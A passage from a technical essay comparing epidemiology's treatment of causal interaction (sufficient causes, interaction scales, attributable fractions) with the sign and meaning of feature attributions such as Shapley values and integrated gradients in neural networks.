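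If "either one suffices" counts as antagonism, independence predicts exactly 14 cases, and additivity of risks becomes the criterion for independence. Another reason Greenland and Poole preferred this criterion is that Miettinen's labels can change depending on which state of an exposure is called its absence. On either definition, 35 cases are too many for independence.

However, the effects of two exposures can be additive in a group without being additive in each member. Imagine a cohort of two people who both stay well without exposure. The first falls ill with smoking, asbestos or both, and the second falls ill only with both. If both people are exposed to smoking alone or to asbestos alone, one falls ill, so the risk is one half. If they are exposed to both, the risk is 1. The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, even though the second person needs both exposures to fall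 ill.

A cohort with no interaction at all would produce the same figures. One person would fall ill whenever exposed to smoke and the other whenever exposed to asbestos. The averages cannot distinguish the cohorts because, under monotonicity, the departure from additivity measures only a difference between two groups of people:

$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00} = P(\text{needs both}) - P(\text{either suffices})$$

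Here $p_{11}$ is the risk with both exposures, $p_{10}$ the risk with smoking only, $p_{01}$ the risk with asbestos only and $p_{00}$ the risk with neither. In the two-person cohort, both probabilities on the right are one half, so they cancel. In the asbestos table, the left side is 35 − 10 − 5 + 1 = 21 per 1,000, so in every 1,000 people there are 21 more who need both exposures than there are people for whom either is enough.

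### A test for joint causes

That calculation assumes that neither exposure ever protects anyone. *Assessing Mechanistic Interaction Between Coinfecting Pathogens for Diarrheal Disease* (VanderWeele, 2012) explains a test that works without this assumption. The test is for a sufficient-cause interaction, meaning that some people would fall ill with both exposures but not with only one.

Suppose that there are no such people. Then each of the 35 people who fall ill with both exposures would also fall ill with smoking alone or with asbestos alone. But only 10 people fall ill with smoking alone and 5 with asbestos alone, so there could be at most 15 cases in the group with both. Since there are 35, at least 20 people must fall ill with both exposures but not with just one. In general, there is a sufficient-cause interaction if

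$$p_{11} > p_{10} + p_{01}$$

Some of those 20 people might also fall ill with neither exposure, if each exposure alone protects them. A stricter test also subtracts the background risk, giving 35 − 10 − 5 − 1 = 19, so at least 19 people fall ill only with both exposures. Dropping the monotonicity assumption weakens the conclusion only slightly here because the interaction is so large.

VanderWeele applied these tests to gut infections that cause diarrhoea. Compared with people who had neither infection, the risk was 2.63 times as high with rotavirus alone, 1.13 times as high with the parasite Giardia alone and 10.72 times as high with both. The joint figure far exceeds the sum of the other two, 3.76, and the result held across the whole 95 per cent confidence interval. For Giardia together with the bacteria *E. coli* or *Shigella*, the joint risk ratio of 3.02 passes the test because it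 exceeds the sum of the separate ratios, 2.77, but the data were also compatible with no interaction.

The test extends to any number of causes. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, proved that to pass, the risk with all the causes present must exceed the sum of the risks with each one missing in turn. They give data from a study of bladder cancer, smoking and two gene variants. The odds of bladder cancer were 6.3 times as high in people with all three factors as in people with none. With each factor missing in turn, the odds ratios were 1.3, 2.6 and 3.4, which add up to 7.3. Odds ratios approximate risk ratios here because bladder cancer is rare, so the data fail the three-way test, since 6.3 is less than 7.3.

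Synergy can be present even when a test for it fails. In the two-person cohort, the joint risk of 1 equals but does not exceed the sum of the separate risks, so the test fails even though one person needs both exposures. The tests also require that the groups do not differ in other causes of the disease. A passed test provides little information about biology. Epidemiologists used to call these results "biologic interaction", but VanderWeele notes that many have dropped the term because two exposures can both be necessary for a disease without acting on each other in the body.

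### Different mechanisms with the same outcomes

Even fully knowing a person's response type may not determine the sufficient causes. VanderWeele and Richardson give an example with three possible causes, A, B and C. If exactly one of B and C is present, the person falls ill with or without A. If both are present, the person falls ill only if A is present too. A alone does not cause illness.

At least two sets of sufficient causes fit these outcomes. Both contain "B without C" and "C without B". To explain why the person falls ill when all three causes are present, one set adds "A with B" and the other adds "A with C". The person's outcomes under all eight combinations therefore don't show whether A works with B or with C.

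VanderWeele and Richardson respond by asking which combinations must appear, alone or as part of a larger combination, in every set that fits. They call such a combination irreducible. A combination is irreducible if, in some situation, the outcome occurs with all its parts in place but not if any one part changes. "B without C" is irreducible, because the person falls ill with B alone but stays well if B is taken away or C is added. "A with B" is not, because the person would be ill without B if C is present, and without A if C is absent.

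The sufficient-cause model is of limited use in data analysis because more than one set of causes can explain the same outcome. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that several mechanisms often fit the same effect in one individual, and concludes that the model is more important for clarifying concepts than for drawing inferences.

### Epidemiology's Shapley values

Some epidemiologists still wanted shares that add up, so that they could compare risk factors. They started from the population attributable fraction, the share of a population's cases that would not occur if a risk factor were absent. Ferguson and O'Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, explain how to remove several factors one after another and record the drop in cases at each step. The drop recorded for each factor depends on the order. In the group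 with both exposures, removing smoking first prevents 30 cases, and removing asbestos afterwards prevents another 4. Removing asbestos first prevents 25 cases, and removing smoking afterwards prevents another 9.

The average attributable fraction takes the mean over all orders:

$$\phi_{\text{smoking}} = \frac{30+9}{2} = 19.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{asbestos}} = \frac{25+4}{2} = 14.5$$

The two numbers add up to 34, as completeness requires. They are 56 and 41 per cent of the 35 cases, which leaves 3 per cent for the background. Both are Shapley values, and Ferguson and O'Connell's formula for any number of risk factors weights the possible subsets in the same way. Climate scientists have also used the formula to divide a simulated change among interacting factors. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proved that it is the Shapley value.

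Ferguson and O'Connell call average fractions the "most convincing" way to make the shares of individual factors add up. In their analysis of stroke data, the average fractions were 26.4 per cent for high blood pressure, 10.1 per cent for smoking and 3.9 per cent for diabetes. The order in which factors were removed mattered most for diabetes. Removing it would prevent only about 2.3 per cent of strokes if smoking and high blood pressure were already gone.

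They also criticise earlier software for ignoring the causal links among risk factors. If smoking raises blood pressure, then a population without smokers will also have lower blood pressure, and a calculation that leaves blood pressure unchanged gives biased results. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, objected to the measures themselves, complaining that existing methods for several risk factors could produce paradoxical or ambiguous results, or needed unrealistic assumptions. They proposed dividing the total according to a sequential ordering of the effects. This avoids averaging over orders that make no causal sense, but the shares then depend heavily on the order chosen. In the asbestos table, whichever exposure the analyst removes first gets the larger share.

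Luo and colleagues reach the average fraction differently, starting with rules for dividing responsibility when a person's response type is known. If only one exposure made a difference, it gets all the responsibility. If the person needed both exposures, or if either would have been enough, each exposure gets half. Averaging over the possible types gives the same result as before, 56 per cent for smoking and 41 per cent for asbestos. The unknown number k does not affect the result, because raising it by one replaces a person who responds only to smoking and a person who responds only to asbestos with two people whose cases count half towards each exposure.

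Luo and colleagues applied several rules to the same published risks of 0.12 per cent with neither exposure, 0.67 per cent with asbestos, 0.95 per cent with smoking and 4.51 per cent with both. The equal split gave smoking 52 per cent of the responsibility and asbestos 46 per cent. A rule that puts more blame on workplace exposure gave asbestos between 56 and 57 per cent and smoking between 40 and 41. Another rule, which reserves part of each case for the person's own vulnerability, gave smoking 33 per cent, asbestos 30 and background factors 37. Which exposure comes out as the main cause therefore depends on a judgement about blame.

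Courts make such judgements too. Luo and colleagues cite *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, a 2011 case whose claimant developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after exposure both at work and in the general environment. The workplace exposure had raised the risk by only about 18 per cent, far less than the doubling required under a common legal rule. The UK Supreme Court still assigned it full responsibility because it had materially increased the risk.

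### What changes when the system can run again

Epidemiologists have to infer response types because each person has only one history. A smoker with lung cancer cannot relive the same ten years without cigarettes. But a researcher can run a neural network on the same input with and without each feature. For two features, four runs show the input's response type directly, so the researcher does not have to assume monotonicity or correct for differences between groups of people.

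Suppose two small networks each take features a and b, which are either 0 or 1. The first network outputs 1 only if both features are 1, and the second outputs 1 if at least one of them is. When both features are 1 and the baseline is zero, both networks output 1, and each feature has a Shapley value of +½ in both. If the researcher then sets a to 0, the first network's output falls to 0, while the second's stays at 1. An attribution of +½ can therefore belong to a feature whose removal reduces the output to 0 or to one whose removal has no effect. The two-person cohort contained the same two response types, but here the researcher can observe each one separately.

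This advantage disappears if the researcher averages over many inputs before looking for interactions. The output may require both features on some inputs and only one on others, and the average effects can then look additive, as they did in the cohort. The number of runs also doubles with each additional feature, so ten features require 1,024 runs and thirty require more than a billion.

Researchers studying a neural network face some of the same modelling choices as epidemiologists. A sufficient cause guarantees an all-or-none outcome, but a logit is a number, so the researcher must choose a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model gives a certain answer. An early feature in the network may also change a later one, as smoking may raise blood pressure, so the researcher must decide whether to let the later feature change or hold it at its original value.

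Reruns also do not establish which sufficient causes are operating. In the example with A, B and C, all eight outcomes were known, but two mechanisms fitted them. A researcher may be able to tell from a network's intermediate activations whether A combines with B or with C.

How to divide a joint effect remains as open a question for networks as for diseases. If four runs of a network gave outputs of 1, 5, 10 and 35, a researcher would know the joint effect of 21 exactly, but could not tell from the outputs how much of it belongs to each feature. Splitting it equally treats the features alike, which may be sensible but is still a convention. Miettinen pointed out that someone deciding about a joint exposure needs only the risks under the various exposures. Similarly, the four outputs are enough to answer any question about removing one feature or both. The researcher needs a rule for dividing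 the joint effect only to give each feature a single number.

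## Does the sign survive a change in how the output is measured?

Comparing the outputs of several runs requires choosing a scale, and in epidemiology that choice can decide the sign of an interaction. In the lung cancer table, the background risk is 1 case per 1,000 people. Asbestos alone multiplies that risk by 5, and smoking alone multiplies it by 10. People exposed to both would have 14 cases per 1,000 if the separate effects added, and 50 if they multiplied. They actually had 35, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale.

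*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) shows the same reversal in real data from 1986, with risks almost identical to the published risks Luo and colleagues used. The joint risk of 4.50 per cent is 2.99 percentage points above the additive expectation but 0.78 times the multiplicative expectation.

The two expectations differ whenever both exposures have an effect. Let r and s be the risk ratios for each exposure alone. Measured in multiples of the background risk, the multiplicative expectation is rs and the additive one is r + s − 1, so the gap between them is

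$$rs - (r + s - 1) = (r-1)(s-1)$$

With ratios of 10 and 5, the gap is 9 × 4 = 36, which is 50 − 14. The gap is zero only if r or s equals 1, meaning that one exposure has no effect. Two exposures that both affect a disease must therefore interact on at least one of the two scales. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that an interaction on some unspecified scale is uninteresting, because it shows only that both exposures have an effect. *Rothman diagrams* (2025) likewise treats it as normal for effects to vary with the scale.

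### Arguments for each scale

The main argument for the additive scale is that it shows how many people a treatment would help. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2 to 5 per cent in patients without a certain gene variant, and from 4 to 9 per cent in patients with it. A hospital with 100 doses would cure three extra patients in the first group and five in the second. But the risk ratio is higher in the first group (2.5, against 2.25 in the second), so a hospital that chose by risk ratio would cure fewer patients. The additive scale also fits the tests for sufficient causes, which compare sums of risks.

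The multiplicative scale is popular largely because it is convenient. Logistic regression, the usual model for a yes-or-no outcome, multiplies odds, and standard software prints the result. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, only one of which reported an additive measure of interaction. Ratios may also vary less between populations. Of 125 meta-analyses, 47 per cent showed detectable differences between studies when the effect was measured as a risk difference, and 35 per cent did when it was measured as an odds ratio. But VanderWeele and Knol point out that this may only reflect a difference in statistical power.

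Some researchers choose the scale from a theory of how the causes act. *Annual Research Review*, which covers developmental disorders such as autism, argues for a multiplicative scale when one cause creates a vulnerable group and a later cause acts on that group. But the reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism, so researchers can't infer how the causes act from the scale.

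Risk ratios give different impressions depending on whether one counts deaths or survivors. In 1958, Mindel Sheps suggested comparing the chances of falling ill if the exposure protects, and the chances of staying well if it harms. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), which takes its title from her paper, defends this solution.

*Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) explains the rule for harmful exposures with Russian roulette. One bullet in six chambers leaves a player with five sixths of whatever chance of survival they had before. If a player already had a 10 per cent risk of dying from something else, the game raises their total risk of dying to 25 per cent, and if they had a 40 per cent risk, it rises to 50 per cent. The risk ratios are 2.5 and 1.25 and the differences are 15 and 10 points, but the survival ratio is five sixths for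 both players. For a protective exposure, the paper uses a trial of blood-pressure treatment, which cut the five-year risk of stroke from 20 to 12 per cent in one group and from 1.5 to 0.9 per cent in another, a risk ratio of 0.6 in both.

Smoking and asbestos are both harmful, so under Sheps's rule we count the people who stay well. If survival ratios multiply, the expected share of people with both exposures who stay well is 0.995 × 0.990 / 0.999 = 0.986, or 13.96 cases per 1,000. The additive expectation is almost the same, at 14, and the two scales will nearly agree for any rare harm. By this rule, the interaction in the table is positive.

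*Shall we count the living or the dead?* shows that Sheps's preferred ratio stays the same between groups of patients only under certain biological conditions. Colnet and colleagues generally prefer the risk difference, partly because a population's risk difference is the average of its subgroups' risk differences, weighted by subgroup size. Sheps's rule also gives no guidance for an exposure that harms some people and protects others, and features inside a network often behave the same way.

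*Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* proves that if the risk ratios for death and for survival agree on which group benefits most from a treatment, the risk difference and the odds ratio agree with them. In the lung cancer table, the two risk ratios disagree. Removing asbestos divides the risk by 5 among non-smokers and by 3.5 among smokers, but it raises the chance of staying well by 0.4 per cent among non-smokers and by 2.6 per cent among smokers.

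More data would not settle which scale is correct. The blog post *Interaction* gives the example of a vaccine against a form of meningitis in Australia. Before the vaccine, there were 4.5 cases a year per 100,000 people in indigenous communities and 1.7 elsewhere. Afterwards there were 0.5 and 0.1. The difference between the two rates fell from 2.8 to 0.4, while their ratio grew from 2.6 to 5, so whether the disparity rose or fell depends on the scale. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, advise epidemiologists to examine both scales and to report when the results conflict.

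### When a feature's own sign reverses

The direction of an effect in one fixed context is the same on any increasing scale. For example, smoking raises the number of cases among asbestos workers from 5 to 35, which is an increase in risk, log-risk and odds. Changing the scale also can't remove a crossover, where the effect has opposite directions in different groups. VanderWeele and Knol describe a breast cancer trial in which younger women with low levels of a hormone receptor did better without the drug tamoxifen, while all other groups did better with it. No increasing scale could make the drug look helpful to everyone or harmful to everyone.

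But an attribution usually averages a feature's effects over several contexts. If the feature raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, the sign of the average depends on which effect is larger, and that can depend on the scale used to measure the output.

Take a model with two features whose output is the log-odds of some answer. Its log-odds are −4 with neither feature, −1 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 0 with both. Adding the first feature to neither raises the log-odds by 3, from −4 to −1. Adding it after the second lowers them by 2, from 2 to 0. Its Shapley value is the mean of the two effects:

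$$\phi_1^{\text{log-odds}} = \frac{3 + (-2)}{2} = +0.5$$

To repeat the calculation for probabilities, convert each log-odds value z with the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| First only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Second only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |

The first feature now adds 0.269 − 0.018 = 0.251 when it comes first and subtracts 0.881 − 0.500 = 0.381 when it comes second:

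$$\phi_1^{\text{probability}} = \frac{0.251 - 0.381}{2} = -0.065$$

The model, input, baseline and method are the same, but the feature counts for the answer in log-odds and against it in probability. The second feature's Shapley values are +3.5 in log-odds and +0.547 in probability. Both sets of attributions satisfy completeness, since their totals, 4 and 0.482, match the change in output from neither feature to both. The sign reverses because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. The first feature's rise of 3 in log-odds happens mostly where the curve is flat, and its fall of 2 happens where the curve is steeper.

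With a baseline averaged over data, as in SHAP, an attribution's sign can differ between log-odds and probability even if the model has no interactions in log-odds. Suppose a model has a single feature, and half of the people in the background data have log-odds of 5 and half have −1, for an average of 2. For a person with log-odds of 1.9, the feature's attribution is 1.9 − 2 = −0.1. In probabilities, the background average is (0.993 + 0.269)/2 = 0.631 and the person's value is 0.870, so the attribution is +0.239.

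Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often Shapley values change sign with the choice of output in logistic models with two independent, normally distributed features. They simulated a million inputs for each setting. When the two features' contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1, the Shapley values for log-odds and probability had different signs in 6 per cent of cases if the average log-odds was 0, and in 11 per cent if it was 1. The signs almost never differed when the standard deviations were a hundred times smaller, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over a short range. When they were a hundred times larger, the signs differed in 21 per cent of cases. Kumar and Chandran also compared Shapley values for log-odds with those for the model's yes-or-no decision, and found different signs in 22 to 24 per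 cent of cases when the standard deviations were 2 and 1.

The same averaging problem affects attributions meant as weights of evidence. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proves that Shapley values recover the weights if the model's probabilities are correct, absent features follow their conditional distribution, and the method averages probabilities before converting them to log-odds. Suppose half the borrowers in one group have log-odds of default of 0 and the other half have 4, while everyone in a second group of the same size has 1.5. The first group has higher average log-odds (2 against 1.5) but a lower default rate (74 per cent against 82 per cent). Being in the first group is therefore evidence against default, but an attribution that averages log-odds gives it a positive sign.

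### A condition for every scale

One can derive exactly when a Shapley value keeps its sign on every increasing scale. Let g be any increasing function of the output, such as the conversion from log-odds to probability. Write $w_S$ for the fraction that weights each group S in the Shapley formula. On the new scale, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i(g) = \sum_S w_S\,\Big[g\big(f(S\cup\{i\})\big) - g\big(f(S)\big)\Big]$$

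The weights add up to 1, so this compares two weighted lists of outputs, one with feature i and one without it. For any threshold t, let $Q_{\text{with}}(t)$ be the share of the weight in the first list that lies above t, and $Q_{\text{without}}(t)$ the same share for the second list. Now arrange all the different outputs in increasing order, $y_1 < y_2 < \dots < y_m$. The value of g at any output is $g(y_1)$ plus the sizes of all the steps up to that output. Each step therefore counts once for every bit of weight above it:

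$$\phi_i(g) = \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \big[g(y_{k+1}) - g(y_k)\big]\,\big[Q_{\text{with}}(y_k) - Q_{\text{without}}(y_k)\big]$$

The first bracket is positive for every increasing g. If the second is never negative, the Shapley value is positive on every increasing scale, or zero if the two lists are identical. If the second bracket is negative for some step, a scale that stretches this step enough and shrinks the others makes the whole sum negative. The Shapley value is therefore positive on every increasing scale exactly when the outputs with the feature have at least as much weight above every threshold as the outputs without it, and more above at least one. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. The condition for a negative sign is the same with the two lists swapped.

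In the two-feature example each list has two equally weighted outputs, so it is enough to sort them and compare the smallest with the smallest and the largest with the largest. The first feature has −1 and 0 with it, and −4 and 2 without it. Since −1 is more than −4 but 0 is less than 2, neither list dominates. The formula reduces to

$$\phi_1(g) = \tfrac12\big[g(-1) - g(-4)\big] - \tfrac12\big[g(2) - g(0)\big]$$

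The first feature's sign depends only on whether the gap between −4 and −1 is larger or smaller than the gap between 0 and 2 on the chosen scale. The output is 0 or 2 with the second feature and −4 or −1 without it, so the second feature's sign is positive on every increasing scale.

The condition also covers averages over background data if each background row counts as a separate context. In the one-feature model, the list with the feature contains only 1.9, and the list without it contains −1 and 5, so neither dominates. A researcher who has the outputs for an exact Shapley value can check dominance without running the model again, but with many features, getting those outputs takes too many runs to be practical.

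Dominance always holds for a monotone effect, one that never changes direction, but it can also hold without one. Suppose the output is 0 with neither feature, 3 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 1 with both. The first feature adds 3 on its own but subtracts 1 when the second is present. The outputs with the first feature, 1 and 3, dominate those without it, 0 and 2, so its Shapley value is positive on every increasing scale. Yet removing it from the actual input, where both features are present, raises the output from 1 to 2, so a sign that holds on every increasing scale can still be wrong on the removal reading.

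Methods that do not average over contexts avoid the problem. Occlusion compares two outputs, and an increasing function cannot reverse their order. For the gradient, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial g(f)}{\partial x_i} = g'(f)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Measuring the output as $g(f)$ instead of $f$ multiplies a feature's gradient by $g'(f)$, so the gradient keeps its sign if $g'(f)$ is positive. Integrated gradients averages these gradients along a path, and $g'(f)$ can give some points more weight than others. The attribution's sign can therefore reverse if the feature's gradient changes sign along the path.

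### Logits and probabilities in language models

A language model chooses among many options, and this creates a further difficulty. The probability of option A depends on every logit:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

This formula is the softmax, where $z_k$ is the logit of option k. The probability of A depends on the other options' logits as well as A's, so even a method that uses a single context can give a feature different signs for A's logit and A's probability.

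Suppose options A and B are tied at 50 per cent, and a feature raises A's logit by 1 and B's by 3. A is now 2 logits behind B, so its probability falls to $1/(1+e^2)$ = 0.12. An attribution to A's logit gives the feature +1, even though the feature makes A much less likely.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the slope of the probability in some feature x, which rearranges to

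$$\frac{\partial p_A}{\partial x} = p_A\left(\frac{\partial z_A}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

A's probability rises only if its logit rises faster than the logits do on average, with each option weighted by its probability. At the tie, the logits rise by an average of 2 for each unit of the feature and A's logit rises by only 1, so A's probability falls. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so two networks can give identical probabilities even though the gradients of their logits differ.

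*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this in an image classifier by adding the same amount to every logit. The amount depends strongly on one position in a late layer. The probabilities and the heatmaps based on them do not change, but heatmaps based on logits become badly distorted.

The main choices of output can be compared on the tied options and on the earlier two-feature example, with A as the answer and B as its only alternative:

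| Output to explain | Effect of raising A's logit by 1 and B's by 3 | First feature's Shapley value in the earlier example | Does a constant added to all logits matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | +1 | Depends on the separate logits | Yes |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | −2 | +0.5 | No |
| Log-probability of A | −1.43 | +1.07 | No |
| Probability of A | −0.38 | −0.065 | No |

The logit difference removes anything that A and B share, and with two options it is the log-odds of A. With more options, it only compares A with B. If A, B and C are tied and a feature adds 1 to A's logit, nothing to B's and 3 to C's, the difference between A and B rises by 1 while A's probability falls from 33 to 11 per cent. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves for one family of image methods that a heatmap for the probability is a sum of the logit differences against all the other classes,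 each weighted in proportion to that class's probability.

Log-probability has the weakness that Sheps noticed in risk ratios. In the two-feature example, the first feature's Shapley value is +1.07 for the log-probability of A and +0.57 for the log-probability of B, so the feature appears to favour two opposite answers. This cannot happen with logit differences or probabilities, because exchanging the two answers reverses the sign of each attribution.

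Probabilities barely move when the model is nearly certain. A rise of 1 in log-odds adds 23 percentage points at 50 per cent, but less than half a point at 99.3 per cent. Lerma and Lucas therefore allow logits for methods that rely on a single gradient, such as Grad-CAM, a popular way of making heatmaps. They recommend probabilities otherwise, including for integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the opposite. In its tests, methods of the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. Those tests reward finding the right region of an image, so they do not show which choice gives the right sign.

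Papers and tools differ in how they measure the output. Most image methods in the Grad-CAM family use logits, but Lerma and Lucas found implementations of Grad-CAM that use probabilities. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains the log-odds of one classifier and the logit of another, and does not compare the sizes of their attributions. For language models, circuit-tracer computes effects on output logits, while Arora and colleagues explain the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Of these last two measures, only the logit difference would give a minus sign in the example with the tied options.

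Kumar and Chandran recommend choosing which output to explain based on what the explanation is for. A bank that wants to know its expected losses should explain the probability of default, and one that wants to justify a refusal should explain the decision. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to know what makes a language model give an answer more often should explain the answer's probability, which is how often the model gives it when sampled. Someone who wants weights of evidence needs log-odds, because the weights of independent evidence add up on that scale. If a feature's attributions for probability and log-odds have opposite signs, the feature has no single direction to report, and its effects in the separate contexts are more informative than either average.

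## Does the sign survive a change of baseline or of the other features present?

Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and not smoking lowers it. Both statements describe the same difference, between 10 cases per 1,000 smokers and 1 per 1,000 non-smokers, but use different reference groups. A vaccine has a natural reference group, the people who have not had it, but a characteristic such as sex has none.

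Greenland and Poole showed in *Invariants and noninvariants in the concept of interdependent effects* that the choice of reference can decide whether two causes appear to interact. For example, by Miettinen's definitions, smoking and asbestos are independent in a person who would get lung cancer from either one. But if we treat not smoking as the exposure, so that smokers are the reference group, the same definitions make not smoking and asbestos antagonistic in this person, because asbestos blocks the protection that not smoking would otherwise give.

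Additivity is a more stable criterion, because effects that add up under one coding of the exposures add up under every other. But recoding one exposure reverses the sign of the interaction. In the lung cancer table, the departure from additivity is 21 cases per 1,000 when smoking is the exposure and 5 − 1 − 35 + 10 = −21 when not smoking is the exposure.

### What counts as absence

A feature attribution measures a feature's effect relative to a baseline. In the linear model 2a − 3b + 1, b = 1 has an attribution of −3 if the baseline value of b is 0, and +3 if it is 2. Both are correct, because b = 1 gives a lower output than b = 0 and a higher output than b = 2. Even in this model, which has no interactions or curves, a reader can't interpret the sign without knowing the baseline.

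*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says the baseline defines what counts as a feature's absence, and calls the common choice of all zeros "often pathological". With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the model recognises penguins by their black heads. The path from a black image to a photograph also starts with inputs unlike the training data, where training has done little to constrain the model's gradients. An average of the training data may be a better baseline, but it can still be unlike any real input.

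The choice of baseline can reverse a feature's sign. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) computed Shapley values for one rejected loan applicant and one model, using several sets of background data as the baseline. The applicant's value for one feature counted against refusal when compared with everyone in the training data, but towards refusal when compared with similar applicants whom the model accepted. The first comparison may interest the model's developer, but an applicant who wants to reverse the decision needs the second. On three public datasets, using each applicant's 100 nearest accepted neighbours as background data gave the best results on a measure that Albini and colleagues designed for this purpose.

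In medicine, zero is an especially poor way to represent absence, because a healthy patient does not have a blood pressure of zero. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes using a healthy version of the same patient as the baseline. Measurements that the disease leaves unchanged are equal in the patient and this baseline, so integrated gradients gives them an attribution of zero. The paper also proves that the upper limit on a baseline's error is smaller when the baseline is closer to the perfect healthy version. With this approach, a plus sign has a clear meaning only if someone can construct a realistic healthy version of the patient.

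### A feature that helps only up to a point

Knowing the baseline does not tell a reader what would happen if the feature changed. Suppose x is the dose of a drug and its benefit is

$$f(x) = x(2 - x)$$

The benefit of a dose x is 2x − x², which rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at a dose of 1, then falls back to 0 at a dose of 2. A patient who takes 1.5 gets a benefit of 0.75. Since dose is the only feature, every complete method with a baseline of 0 must attribute the whole difference, +0.75, to it. But the slope, 2 − 2x, is −1 at this dose, and raising the dose to 1.6 lowers the benefit to 0.64.

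The accounting and removal readings both hold here, because the patient is better off with the drug than without it. A doctor would go wrong only by taking the plus sign to mean that more of the drug would help. A different baseline can also change the sign. With a baseline dose of 1, the attribution is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. It is negative for every baseline between 0.5 and 1.5, and positive for those below 0.5 or above 1.5. With a baseline of 2, the attribution is again +0.75, but it reflects the benefit of taking less of the drug.

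Albini and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their loan examples, where two applicants had similar Shapley values for a feature but one needed to raise it and the other to lower it. They therefore give each Shapley value a second sign, which shows whether similar applicants who were accepted have higher or lower values of that feature on average.

### Effects that cancel

Other features can also reverse a feature's effect. The smallest example of such a crossover is exclusive-or, one of the sixteen response types, in which the output is 1 when exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. Turning the first feature on raises the output by 1 if the second is off and lowers it by 1 if the second is on.

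When both features are on, the output is 0. With both off as the baseline, the Shapley value averages +1 and −1, so each feature gets 0. Integrated gradients agrees if the function between the four corners is a + b − 2ab, because the slope falls evenly from +1 to −1 along the path. Other baselines give other answers for the same input:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | First feature | Second feature |
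|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second on | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Only the first on | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| All four combinations, equally weighted | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

All four rows satisfy completeness. In the first row, the zeros look like the attributions of features that the model ignores, although turning off either feature would raise the output to 1. Reporting the +1 and the −1 separately would avoid the cancellation.

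Looking at other inputs can reveal a cancelled effect, but not always. With the four combinations as background data, the first feature's Shapley value is −0.25 when both features are on and +0.25 when only the first is on, so its average absolute value is 0.25. Researchers often use such averages to decide which features to discard. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can fail. In its example, all the data lie on a ring, and the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring, although the function depends on that feature.

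The example works because SHAP mixes features from different data points. Some mixtures fall off the ring, where the function can take values that cancel the feature's effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a feature is irrelevant over all such mixtures exactly when its SHAP value is zero for every mixture. They recommend shuffling each column of the data before computing SHAP values. This fixes the test for whether a feature matters, but the test averages absolute SHAP values, so it loses the direction of the feature's effect.

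### A theorem about complete methods

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no attribution method that is both complete and linear can handle every case like the drug dose and exclusive-or. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues first posted the result in 2022, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2024.

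The theorem treats reading an attribution as a statistical test. A user sees an input and its attributions, and wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved by at most δ. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature in this range, and the alternative that it falls. The user may use any rule to turn attributions into a decision, including one that involves chance.

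Specificity is the probability that the user accepts the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when it is false. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any complete and linear method and any rule, the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user can reach this limit while ignoring the attributions. For example, a user who rejects the null hypothesis 90 per cent of the time, whatever the model, has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1.

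The theorem further assumes that the feature can take values outside the range of interest and that some of the baseline lies there. A single training example outside the range is enough. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either of the two ways within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Even moderately sized ReLU networks meet this condition, because they can reproduce such functions exactly.

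Two small models show how the proof works. In both, the input is x = 1.5, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about values from 1.3 to 1.7. In this range, the first model's output is x, which rises with x, and the second model's output is 3 − x, which falls as x increases. Both output 1.5 at x = 1.5. Below this range, a straight line joins each model's output to 0.5 at x = 0. Both attributions are therefore 1.5 − 0.5 = +1.

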